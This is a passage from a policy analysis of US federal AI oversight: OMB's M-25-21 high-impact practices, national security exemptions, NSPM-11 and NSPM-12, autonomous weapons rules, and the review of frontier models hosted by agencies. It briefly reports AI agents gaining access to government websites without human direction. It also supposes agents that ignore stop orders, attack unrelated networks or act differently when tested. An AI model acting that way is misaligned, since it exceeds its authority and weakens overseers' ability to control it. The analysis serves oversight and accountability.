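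| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible effects, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person accepting the risk | The reviewer works for the same agency and has no veto |
| Monitoring | Keep testing the system and have people look for harm or unexpected changes | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the system | The agency decides how often |
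| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and build in a fail-safe | The fail-safe applies only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices for their high-impact uses. They must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply. For a new use, they must complete the impact assessment before deployment.

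M-25-21 requires a little more than NEPA, which only requires an agency to study the harm. The agency must also stop using a high-impact system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". But OMB doesn't define "proper", and the agency itself decides whether its mitigation is proper. An official who signs the assessment has usually decided that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Most of the practices come from OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Langevin's comparison, the Trump administration kept impact assessments, testing, monitoring, training and human oversight. It dropped the plain-language public notice, the duty to notify affected people, their option to choose a human instead, and the specific steps against discrimination. It added a cost analysis and a signature from whoever accepts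 the risk.

The signature improves accountability because it identifies a person who can later be asked why they approved the system. The loss of notice matters more to the public, because a claimant who doesn't know that a model processed their file is unlikely to ask for a human review.

The 2024 version also tied AI reviews to an agency's existing security process. Chief AI officers had to set up controls against the use of non-compliant AI and help colleagues weigh AI risks when granting an authorisation to operate, the formal approval a system needs before it runs. This gave the agency a convenient point to block a system. OMB left this link to security approval out of the officers' duties in 2025, though they still oversee compliance in general.

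### One model, three jobs

Under OMB's test, whether an AI system is high-impact depends on what an agency does with its output. In its 2024 response to comments, OMB said its guidance was mainly about context, whereas FedRAMP deals with security controls that apply broadly. A text-summarising system, for example, would need different assessments and tests depending on how the agency used it.

Judging risk by use works fairly well for harm to the people a decision affects, since a model that is harmless when drafting a newsletter can be dangerous when reading X-rays. But a model that can break into networks has that ability whatever it is used for, and M-25-21 doesn't make dangerous capability a reason for review. An agency could use Astra for summaries, label the use low-risk and never look at OpenAI's Critical rating.

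Some of the memorandum's language is broader. OMB directs agencies to "prioritize the use of AI that is safe, secure, and resilient", without limiting this to high-impact uses. It also lists outputs that make it easier for people to cause deliberate harm as a source of AI risk. An official could cite both passages as reasons to consider the Critical rating, but neither requires a test, a document or a decision by anyone in particular.

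**America.gov**, the government's new portal, runs on Gemini and Grok and draws on about 29,000 official websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. It currently answers questions and tells people where to find services. On the most natural reading of M-25-21, this use isn't high-impact, because no agency bases a decision on the answers. A wrong answer about a Medicare deadline could still leave someone without coverage for months, but the user, not an agency, would have relied on it.

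There is some support for treating an automated helper for the public as high-impact. The categories presumed to be high-impact include the "ability to apply" for critical services, and people who get bad directions may never apply. Government Executive reports that Veterans Affairs put a voice bot for its call centres on its list of high-impact uses.

The answer will probably change when the portal starts handling transactions such as passport renewal. MeriTalk expected these later in 2026, but FedScoop and Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reported that they would come in 2027. Financial Express' *Trump unveils AI-powered govt portal* notes that a system that helps complete a renewal needs access to identity systems, government databases and agency processes. If the AI rejects a document or decides that someone isn't eligible, its output is a principal basis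 for a decision about a critical service. If it only fills in a form that a passport officer then reads, the administration could argue that the officer makes the decision.

It is also unclear who would carry out the review. The President's order directed the head of GSA, the White House's National Design Studio and the director of OMB to establish the portal. OMB would therefore oversee the compliance of a system it helps run. GSA's AI inventory doesn't sort uses by risk level, and the White House did not immediately reply when FedScoop asked about the contracts and privacy protections behind the portal.

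TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* cites an Associated Press report that the portal's chatbot at first answered questions on the 2020 election, presidential term limits and climate change, and that some of the answers then changed. The operators may have had a good reason, but the changes are still some reason to monitor the chatbot. Unless the use is high-impact, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to monitor or document such changes.

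Suppose the benefits office uses Astra to read claims and recommend whether to pay them, and officials approve most recommendations without opening the file. This use is clearly high-impact because it affects access to a critical service, and the uses presumed to be high-impact include deciding claims, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud.

The office could test the model on several thousand old claims whose correct results it already knows. It doesn't need the weights, because OMB accepts tests that only query the service. The assessment would have to compare the model with the existing process, and a reviewer who hadn't helped to develop the tool would comment before an official signed. The office could handle appeals by adapting its existing procedure. It would need to repeat the assessment if the developer later replaced the model with one that behaved differently enough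 to make the old tests misleading.

**A coding agent.** If the same office gives Astra access to its network to repair old software by writing and running code, it could plausibly conclude that the use isn't high-impact, because repairing software isn't a decision about anyone, and skip all seven practices. But the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws matters most in this job. Engadget reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents had gained access to US and Australian government websites without human direction. Such harm is a side effect of the agent's work, so looking for a decision based on its output is likely to miss it.

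An agent whose commands take effect immediately is arguably high-impact, because the definition covers "actions" as well as decisions and the agent's output is the whole basis for the action. This argument is strong if the agent can change the system that pays claimants, because a mistake could cut off their benefits. It is much weaker if the agent works on a separate copy of the software. Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include a tool that detects unusual behaviour and responds automatically, so the label can extend to security software.

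Even with the label, the office might learn little about the danger to other people's networks. The assessment must cover purpose, data, costs and possible effects, but the only effects specifically listed are those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The required fail-safe would help if the office could cut the agent off quickly. Federal information security law applies with or without the label, and would require the office to consider how to protect its own systems from the agent.

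### What agencies had done by April 2026

Veterans Affairs had nearly half of the high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory (215 of 445), according to Government Executive. High-impact uses made up a smaller share of the inventory than the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of 2024, which were roughly 16% of the total, according to FedScoop. The share fell partly because NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly in research. Adding several hundred low-risk projects lowers the percentage even if no agency relaxes its standards.

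For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026 and checked the answers against updated inventories. The results for six of them were:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in operation | Completed the compliance fields for all 90; retired four others or returned them to development |
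| Labor | 1 | Reported that it had met every requirement and had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said that it had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in operation | Had not met all the requirements; removed the label from a records system |
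| Energy | 2 in operation before the update | Removed the label from both |

Veterans Affairs has the most impressive result, given how many systems it had to cover. Four of its systems went out of operation, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the inventory shows only that officials filled in the fields, not whether the tests were any good or whether a reviewer's objections changed anything.

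The Energy Department removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Copilot Studio, which people use to build their own AI assistants. This may well have been correct, since general office software is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the stakes of using such a tool depend on what staff build with it, and a label for the whole product gives little information about that.

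The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories, so the public couldn't tell whether they had followed the practices. Some of them run very sensitive systems. Homeland Security agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against biometric records. A partial government shutdown had reduced the department's capacity for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

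Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that since March 2024 agencies had been working on practices similar to those the deadline covered. The change of memorandum may have slowed them, but most of the work carried over.

### What auditors and researchers have found

In a 2023 audit of 20 agencies' AI inventories, GAO found that only five agencies had given comprehensive information for every use they reported. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided weren't AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, and later reported that agencies had carried out only four of them by July 2025.

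The Small Business Administration did not complete the first step, publishing an inventory of its AI use cases, until March 2026, as Collins (2026) reported in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. From 2021 to 2023, its officials believed they had nothing to report. In 2024 they compiled an internal list but didn't publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

FedScoop reported that the agency then identified no high-impact uses. But the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes, and the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact include both loan decisions and fraud detection. The agency may have stopped using those tools or decided that staff, rather than the tools, made the decisions. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation.

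GAO has also criticised OMB's guidance. It asked a panel of experts to identify the main privacy challenges in using AI and found that OMB had fully addressed two of the ten they named (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). For example, OMB hadn't clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum carefully and still do a poor privacy review.

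Langevin attributes much of the uneven compliance to staffing. Some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others also hold an unrelated job. Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and GSA has an AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures, even though decisions about supervision and parole are among the most serious that an AI system could influence.

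Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, could check whether the assessments are accurate. M-25-21 does not change their powers, but it gives them no specific role in the review. They would do so only if they chose AI compliance over the many other subjects they could audit.

### What the public can enforce

A member of the public probably can't sue an agency just for skipping one of the seven practices. M-25-21 sets out duties that agencies owe to OMB, and the January 2025 executive order behind it includes the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

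People keep whatever rights they have under other laws. In 2024 OMB stressed that its practices added to existing legal requirements, including any notice that constitutional due process may require. An agency's failure to test a model could help a claimant who appeals a benefits decision. But the Trump administration dropped OMB's notice requirement, so the claimant may never learn that the agency used a model.

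Outsiders have a better chance of enforcing the inventories than any other part of the system, because Congress required them by statute. A plaintiff would still need standing, and a successful suit would produce only a list of uses. The agency would still decide which uses to label high-impact.

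## Which systems and uses are exempt from review?

An agency can lawfully skip the seven minimum practices if its AI is exempt. The largest exemption covers national security systems, which include most computer systems used for intelligence and military work. Other exemptions depend on which agency is using the AI, how it got the product, or whether the project is still a trial.

Most of these exemptions are in two memoranda OMB issued on the same day in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) compare the scope of the two in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*. Some AI is exempt from the buying rules but still subject to the rules on use.

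| Exemption | What it removes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | Both memoranda | Separate national security rules |
| Intelligence agencies | Both memoranda | Intelligence law and the agencies' own policies |
| AI embedded in common commercial products | The buying rules | The minimum practices, if the use is high-impact |
| A contractor's incidental use of AI | The buying rules | Information security law and the contract |
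| Some pilots | The minimum practices | Limits on size and length, and tracking by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Particular practices for one use | The remaining practices |

### Exempt agencies, products and projects

The intelligence exemption covers whole organisations, whatever they use AI for. The US intelligence community has 18 members, and several are offices inside civilian departments such as Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. If one of these offices used a chatbot to answer staff questions about leave, M-25-21 wouldn't apply. OMB had little choice about part of this exemption because nothing in the Advancing American AI Act applies to the intelligence community, as OMB pointed out in its 2024 response to comments. The act also excuses the defence department from the AI inventory, but M-25-21 still covers the department's ordinary business software.

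The exemption for common commercial products covers widely available products with "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities", as Lee and colleagues quote it. A word processor with a built-in writing assistant qualifies, but ChatGPT doesn't because it has no purpose apart from AI. A benefits office that bought Astra directly would therefore have to follow M-25-22, while an office that received an equally capable model inside its email software would not. If claims officers began deciding claims with the email assistant, M-25-21 would apply, but by then the office would have lost its best chance to get test results from the seller.

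The contractor exemption makes sense for a consultant who uses a chatbot to tidy up a report. A contractor who uses a coding agent to repair an agency's software is a harder case. The use is arguably incidental, since the agency asked for working software rather than AI, but the agent may have access to the agency's network.

Research is mostly outside the minimum practices because OMB doesn't define a use as high-impact unless someone makes a decision or takes an action based on the model's output. M-25-21 also exempts pilots. An agency can try out a high-impact use without completing the practices if the trial is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. Where possible, people should be able to choose whether to take part. Some exemption of this kind is probably necessary, because an agency can't easily learn how a tool performs in real conditions without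 letting some people use it, but a claimant who loses a pension during a pilot is harmed as much as one who loses it later.

### Waivers

After an agency has labelled a use high-impact, its chief AI officer can still waive one or more of the practices for that use. Under M-25-21, the officer must make a written finding, based on an assessment of the particular system, that the practice would do one of two things:

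- increase risks to safety or rights overall;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

A veterans' hospital might rely on the first ground if testing an alarm system meant switching it off while patients depended on it. The second ground is looser, because the officer decides what is unacceptable and is also responsible for promoting AI at the agency.

When OMB proposed such waivers in its November 2023 draft, commenters objected that the waivers gave the officers too much discretion. Some wanted time limits or no waivers at all. OMB kept the waivers but required the officers to certify each year that they were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification.

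The number of published waivers is uncertain, and it may be a poor measure of how many systems go unreviewed. An agency needs no waiver if it concludes that its AI isn't "a principal basis" for a decision. That conclusion exempts the system from all seven practices, and many agencies reached it in their 2025 inventories.

### What counts as a national security system

The definition comes from a federal information security statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), which Congress wrote to divide responsibility for computer security. It covers any information or telecommunications system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf, if the system's function, operation or use:

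- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, unless the system is for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

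A system also counts, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. That information must be classified under an executive order or an act of Congress in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

Law enforcement and immigration aren't on the list, so a system used for either is exempt only if it also meets one of the listed conditions. The word "involves" makes it easier to qualify, because the statute sets no minimum share of intelligence work.

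| System | Is it a national security system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll software at an army base | No | It is a routine administrative application |
| The same software on a permanently classified network | Yes | The exception for routine applications doesn't extend to classified systems |
| An app that checks a person's face against immigration records | Probably not | Immigration enforcement alone isn't a listed function |
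| A traveller-screening system that intelligence analysts also search | Arguable | It may "involve" intelligence activities, even if border officers do most of the searches |
| A police database with a small counter-terrorism unit among its users | Arguable | The answer depends on whether the unit's work is intelligence or ordinary investigation |

It can be arguable whether a system is a national security system, and the answer matters because OMB excludes AI that is "a component of" one. If a traveller-screening system qualifies, an AI tool inside it is exempt even when a border officer uses the tool to decide whether an ordinary tourist may enter.

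Commenters on the 2023 draft made this objection. They considered the definition too broad and feared that agencies could exempt policing and immigration tools that served only a trivial security purpose. Some asked OMB to cover systems with both civil and security uses explicitly, and others wanted to end the special treatment of the defence department and the intelligence agencies altogether. OMB refused. It replied that:

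- President Biden's October 2023 order had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum;
- federal law limits the grounds for the designation, which agencies should not make "lightly";
- systems with the designation are subject to strict security controls under two presidential directives.

The reply about the President's order was a good one, since OMB could hardly overrule the instruction it was carrying out. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and OMB then chose to keep the exemption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, issued on 12 June 2026, also rescinded the two directives and replaced them with new security rules. NIST's security standards are now the minimum for national security systems, unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. NSA's director can order an agency to act when a system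 faces a substantial threat. These rules deal with intruders, so they wouldn't help a tourist whom an AI tool had wrongly matched to a suspect.

The national security system label brings extra security work, which is a reason to doubt that agencies would use it just to avoid an impact assessment on a minor tool. NSPM-12 may also make it clearer how many systems carry the label. It requires each agency to update an inventory of its national security systems every year, and it ordered a working group, due by 11 August 2026, to determine which systems in civilian agencies belong in the category. Agencies must give their inventories to NSA's director, but NSPM-12 doesn't require them to publish anything, and a list of systems wouldn't show which ones contain AI.

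### NSPM-11 and the rules it replaced

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, sets AI policy for the defence department, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 and the guidance issued under it.

That guidance included a framework that resembled OMB's civilian rules but was stricter in some places. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and listed minimum practices for managing their risks. It banned removing humans from steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. (Congress adopted a similar policy in the defence act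 for fiscal year 2025, which a President can't rescind.) EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 contains no such framework. The old framework ended the day NSPM-11 was signed, and agencies had to wait for its successor, although their internal policies could continue in the meantime.

NSM-25 had "safety" in its official title, according to the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The word does not appear in NSPM-11, which uses only "safeguard" and "safeguarding", for things such as the country, the chain of command and privacy. An agency could do much of the same work under other names, so the missing word doesn't by itself prove that the policy neglects safety. Of NSPM-11's four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability), only the last two could be the source of a duty to check for harm.

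Under the assurance pillar, agencies must test the AI they adopt for security and functionality and make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The White House defined all four words. The pillar also requires agencies to stop companies from disabling AI that a mission depends on, which is mainly a matter for contracts.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | What it leaves open |
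|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Who decides what is required |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions | How high that level must be |
| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives | Whether the objectives are acceptable |
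| Controllability | Being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | How quickly someone must be able to act |

These definitions suit frontier AI better than anything in M-25-21. Controllability directly addresses loss of human control, and steerability concerns a model's internal processes as well as its outputs. Robustness would cover an agent that behaves well in a test but badly on an unfamiliar network. The duty applies to "all AI technologies adopted", so an official can't avoid it by arguing that a tool only assists a person.

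The definitions address misuse much less well. A model that will attack any network its operator names is perfectly steerable, and it is also controllable if it stops when told to. The definitions also do little to protect people harmed by AI-assisted decisions, since a watchlist tool could work as intended and still be unfair.

The accountability pillar covers some of that harm. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible at every level. But its privacy and civil liberties language refers to "American citizens". EPIC points out that constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States, who are most likely to encounter an immigration database. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the prohibitions as unusually clear but notes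 that NSPM-11 doesn't create a body to enforce them or require anyone to report on them.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable to the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He takes controllability to mean that an agency can cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong, which is stricter than what the text requires. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. Their view and EPIC's are easier to reconcile than they seem, because President Trump kept many of the old principles but removed most of the specific steps that would have shown whether an agency was following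 them.

### What the deadlines produced

NSPM-11 left those steps to later documents. The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex was due the same day. The policy was supposed to be consistent with M-25-21 "as appropriate", so it could bring back impact assessments and independent reviewers. The NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to send two White House officials standard methods for testing AI.

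It is uncertain whether officials met these dates. NSPM-11 doesn't require the committee to publish its policy, and it calls for publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may have no way to learn what the rules require. The committee's membership is also a reason for some caution, because under NSPM-12 its members come from the defence department, the intelligence community, NSA and OMB, and three of these four run the systems in question. The commerce department, which contains NIST, can only recommend an adviser.

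The defence department also had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. Until it does, the public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone could exercise that judgement by choosing the area, time and kind of target, and then let the weapon select what to hit. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though people often read it that way.

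The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military uses them. Some types are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences that protect ships or bases from incoming attacks. According to SOFREP, the Deputy Secretary can also bypass either review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid would not need either review, however little human direction it had.

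Critics want different changes. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy's 2023 text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the policy should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because that software may now choose what to strike before any drone is involved. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the definition covers only the drone, a frontier model that picks targets for a human-operated drone may never reach a senior review.

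Meanwhile the department is expanding its use of autonomy. A memo of 30 November 2026 set a goal of having a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange". Like GSA's purpose clause, it emphasises economy. The command's staff could still test carefully, but any instruction to do so would have to come from another document.

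### Review inside the defence department

The department's Responsible AI principles predate NSPM-11. In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO described them as the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. GAO looked closely at ten of the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February. The ten included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of GAO's survey of officials on the ten projects:

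- six had identified risks in using their project in operations;
- four reported requirements that were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI principles;
- three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage, so these figures don't show that the finished systems will be unsafe. The sample is also small. But the third result is worrying because monitoring is one of the few ways to notice that a model behaves differently in the field. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the principles come from a memo rather than a department instruction.

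The office in charge of them is also weak. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan. The council where different parts of the department discuss Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

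In at least one area, the department's rules are stricter than the civilian ones, which may not require any of the seven practices for a coding agent. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires defence teams to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change the AI makes to functions that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also covers national security systems, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports. It fits the danger better than the civilian rules do because it applies to what the AI does to a system, whether or not anyone's benefits depend on the result.

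### Is the exemption justified?

The most obvious argument for the exemption is secrecy. M-25-21 expects agencies to publish inventories and take public comments, and an intelligence agency that did so might reveal whom it watches and how. That is a good reason to keep a review private, but not to leave it to the people who want the system. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, has used its own cleared staff to inspect secret weapons sites for more than three decades.

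The argument for speed is that delay can also kill people, if soldiers face an enemy with better tools. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some reviews, especially if a test takes six months and a better model comes out in three. But a targeting system that misidentifies people is ineffective as well as unsafe. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The need for speed is a stronger reason to shorten committee procedures than to skip testing.

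Supporters of the exemption also rely on command responsibility. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the new policy preserves clear lines of accountability, and Horowitz agrees that humans in the chain of command should answer for military AI. A commander can face discipline or a court martial, which is more than most civilian officials risk when they sign an impact assessment. But punishment comes after the harm, and it works best when the commander could have foreseen the problem. Few commanders can tell whether a frontier model has an unusual ability that its testers missed.

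Critics argue that the government's most dangerous uses of AI get the least outside review. This is broadly true. The public can read about a voice bot at Veterans Affairs but not about most targeting software, and someone wrongly identified as a target cannot appeal. But the difference between military and civilian review is smaller than this suggests, because civilian review is also largely internal and the independent reviewer has no veto. The civilian rules mainly add a fixed list of steps and a public record of which uses went through them.

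Some of that could be done inside the exemption without exposing secrets. GAO reviewed the ten defence projects, including automatic target recognition, at a Senate committee's request and published its findings. But it reviewed a few projects long after the department had chosen to build them, and it can only recommend changes.

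## What review applies when an agency hosts a frontier model?

An agency that hosts a frontier model must go through more review than one that only buys access, but most of that review covers the computers or the building. The review required depends on who runs the computers and what the model is used for.

| What the agency hosts | Main required review | What officials examine | What they can leave out |
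|---|---|---|---|
| A model on a national laboratory's supercomputer | Security authorisation | Whether someone could steal, alter or disable the system | Whether the model behaves as intended |
| A company's data centre on federal land | Environmental review | Power, water, land, air and wildlife | The models inside |
| An unreleased model that a developer has sent for testing | Security authorisation, plus any terms agreed with the developer | Whether the developer's secrets are safe | Harm the model might do to outsiders during a test |

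### A model on a national laboratory's computers

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. A contractor runs the laboratory for the energy department, but federal information security law still applies because it covers systems that contractors operate on an agency's behalf.

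Before the system runs, a senior official must therefore sign an authorisation to operate. Under NIST's standard method, the process works like this:

1. Staff rate the system low, moderate or high, according to the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
2. They choose security controls from NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand, starting with the standard set for that rating.
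3. They put the controls in place, and an assessor checks that they work.
4. The official reads the assessor's findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
5. Staff keep monitoring the system, and the official can withdraw the approval.

For a hosted model, confidentiality means nobody can copy the weights or read the scientists' questions without permission. Integrity means nobody can secretly alter the weights, for example to make the model give wrong answers on one subject. Availability means the model works when the scientists need it.

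A model can pass on all three counts and still behave badly. It might give a convincing but false answer about how a warhead component ages, or continue a task after a scientist has told it to stop. Neither case involves a break-in or tampering, so the security assessor would have no reason to object.

Officials do have some room to consider a model's behaviour. NIST tells them to weigh harm to other organisations and to the country, as well as to their own agency. The standard controls for moderate- and high-impact systems also block unapproved network connections, which restrains a misbehaving agent as much as an intruder. NIST's catalogue includes a control for detecting and stopping outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, but it isn't in any of the three standard sets, so it applies only if an agency chooses to add it.

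NIST is working on guidance specific to AI. In workshop slides from January, NIST (2026) lists "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" among its projects. (An overlay here is a list of security controls adapted to one kind of system, not an overlay statute.) The guidance should help agencies with problems that ordinary software doesn't have, such as hidden instructions in a document that a model reads, but the project is limited to securing AI.

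The Los Alamos agreement did include something closer to a safety review. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety and that the laboratories' use of the model for nuclear security would be carefully reviewed. OpenAI's involvement is useful because few people know the model better. But the promise came from the supplier, and the security rules would have allowed the laboratory to go ahead without it.

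OMB's minimum practices don't apply, because a permanently classified network falls under the national security exemption. NSPM-11 probably does, because the White House defined the "national security enterprise" to include any agency that uses national security systems, which includes the energy department. The memorandum's controllability requirement would therefore cover the hosted model's behaviour as well as its security.

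### The Genesis Mission and the planned military facilities

The energy department's Genesis Mission would use models on a much larger scale. Its platform is meant to produce new scientific models and support robotic laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. The President ordered the energy secretary to meet federal standards on cybersecurity, classification and supply chains, which are again security requirements.

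The robotic laboratories might get more review than the models that direct them. OMB presumes that AI controlling a robot's movements in a workplace is high-impact, so an unclassified laboratory would normally have to complete the seven practices first. The energy department's nuclear safety rule also requires contractors to check whether a change to a nuclear facility could undermine its approved safety analysis. Handing a control system to an AI model would almost certainly count as a change. The case for a review would be weaker if the model only suggested a procedure and a technician carried it out, although a bad suggestion could cause the same accident.

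NSPM-11 also required the President's science adviser and OMB to draw up a roadmap by 3 September 2026 for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap was supposed to include new high-security AI computing facilities and an "AI test range", if Congress provides the money. The range could be a good place to observe how a model behaves before anyone relies on it, but NSPM-11 doesn't require agencies to test a model there before using it.

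The memorandum also required several agencies to start sharing models with one another by 3 October. As with GSA's shared platform, the host and the user can each assume that the other has checked the model.

The definitions in NSPM-11 also focus mostly on security. "AI security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions. If an agent performed well and lost no data but attacked a company unrelated to its task, the attack would be hard to fit into either definition, although the separate controllability requirement would still apply.

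### A private data centre on federal land

In July 2025 the energy department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Under this arrangement, the government leases the site to a company, which owns and runs the computers.

Leasing the land is a federal action, so NEPA applies. Something unusual about the site, such as a protected species, can rule out a categorical exclusion that would otherwise cover the project. Without an exclusion, officials would look at where the electricity comes from, how much water the cooling needs, what the backup generators emit and what the construction would destroy.

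On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed this up, Executive Order 14318. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, roughly what tens of thousands of homes use, along with the power lines and other equipment that serve them. The order made three changes to environmental review:

- Agencies had ten days to tell the Council on Environmental Quality which of their existing exclusions could help such projects.
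- The council was to work with agencies on new exclusions for data-centre work that normally has no significant effect.
- Agencies must presume that a project isn't a major federal action merely because it receives federal loans, grants or tax breaks worth less than half its cost.

The order itself created no exclusions. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also proposed new ones and urged agencies to use each other's, which Congress has allowed since 2023. Each agency sets its own exclusions, so there is no single one for data centres.

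The energy department already had an exclusion for support buildings in developed areas, including buildings for "computer and data processing services". That exclusion fits a modest computer building next to a laboratory fairly well. Using it for a commercial complex with its own gas turbines would probably draw a lawsuit. Exclusions for smaller parts of a project, such as a power line upgrade, are easier to defend.

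The presumption about funding doesn't help a company that builds on federal land, because the lease is a federal decision no matter who pays for the building. It matters more for projects on private land, which may now avoid NEPA review even with a large federal loan.

NEPA review covers only physical effects, so an agency that writes a full environmental impact statement for a data centre has no more reason to ask what the tenant is training there than one that uses a categorical exclusion. After the *Seven County* ruling, judges will rarely tell an agency to look further.

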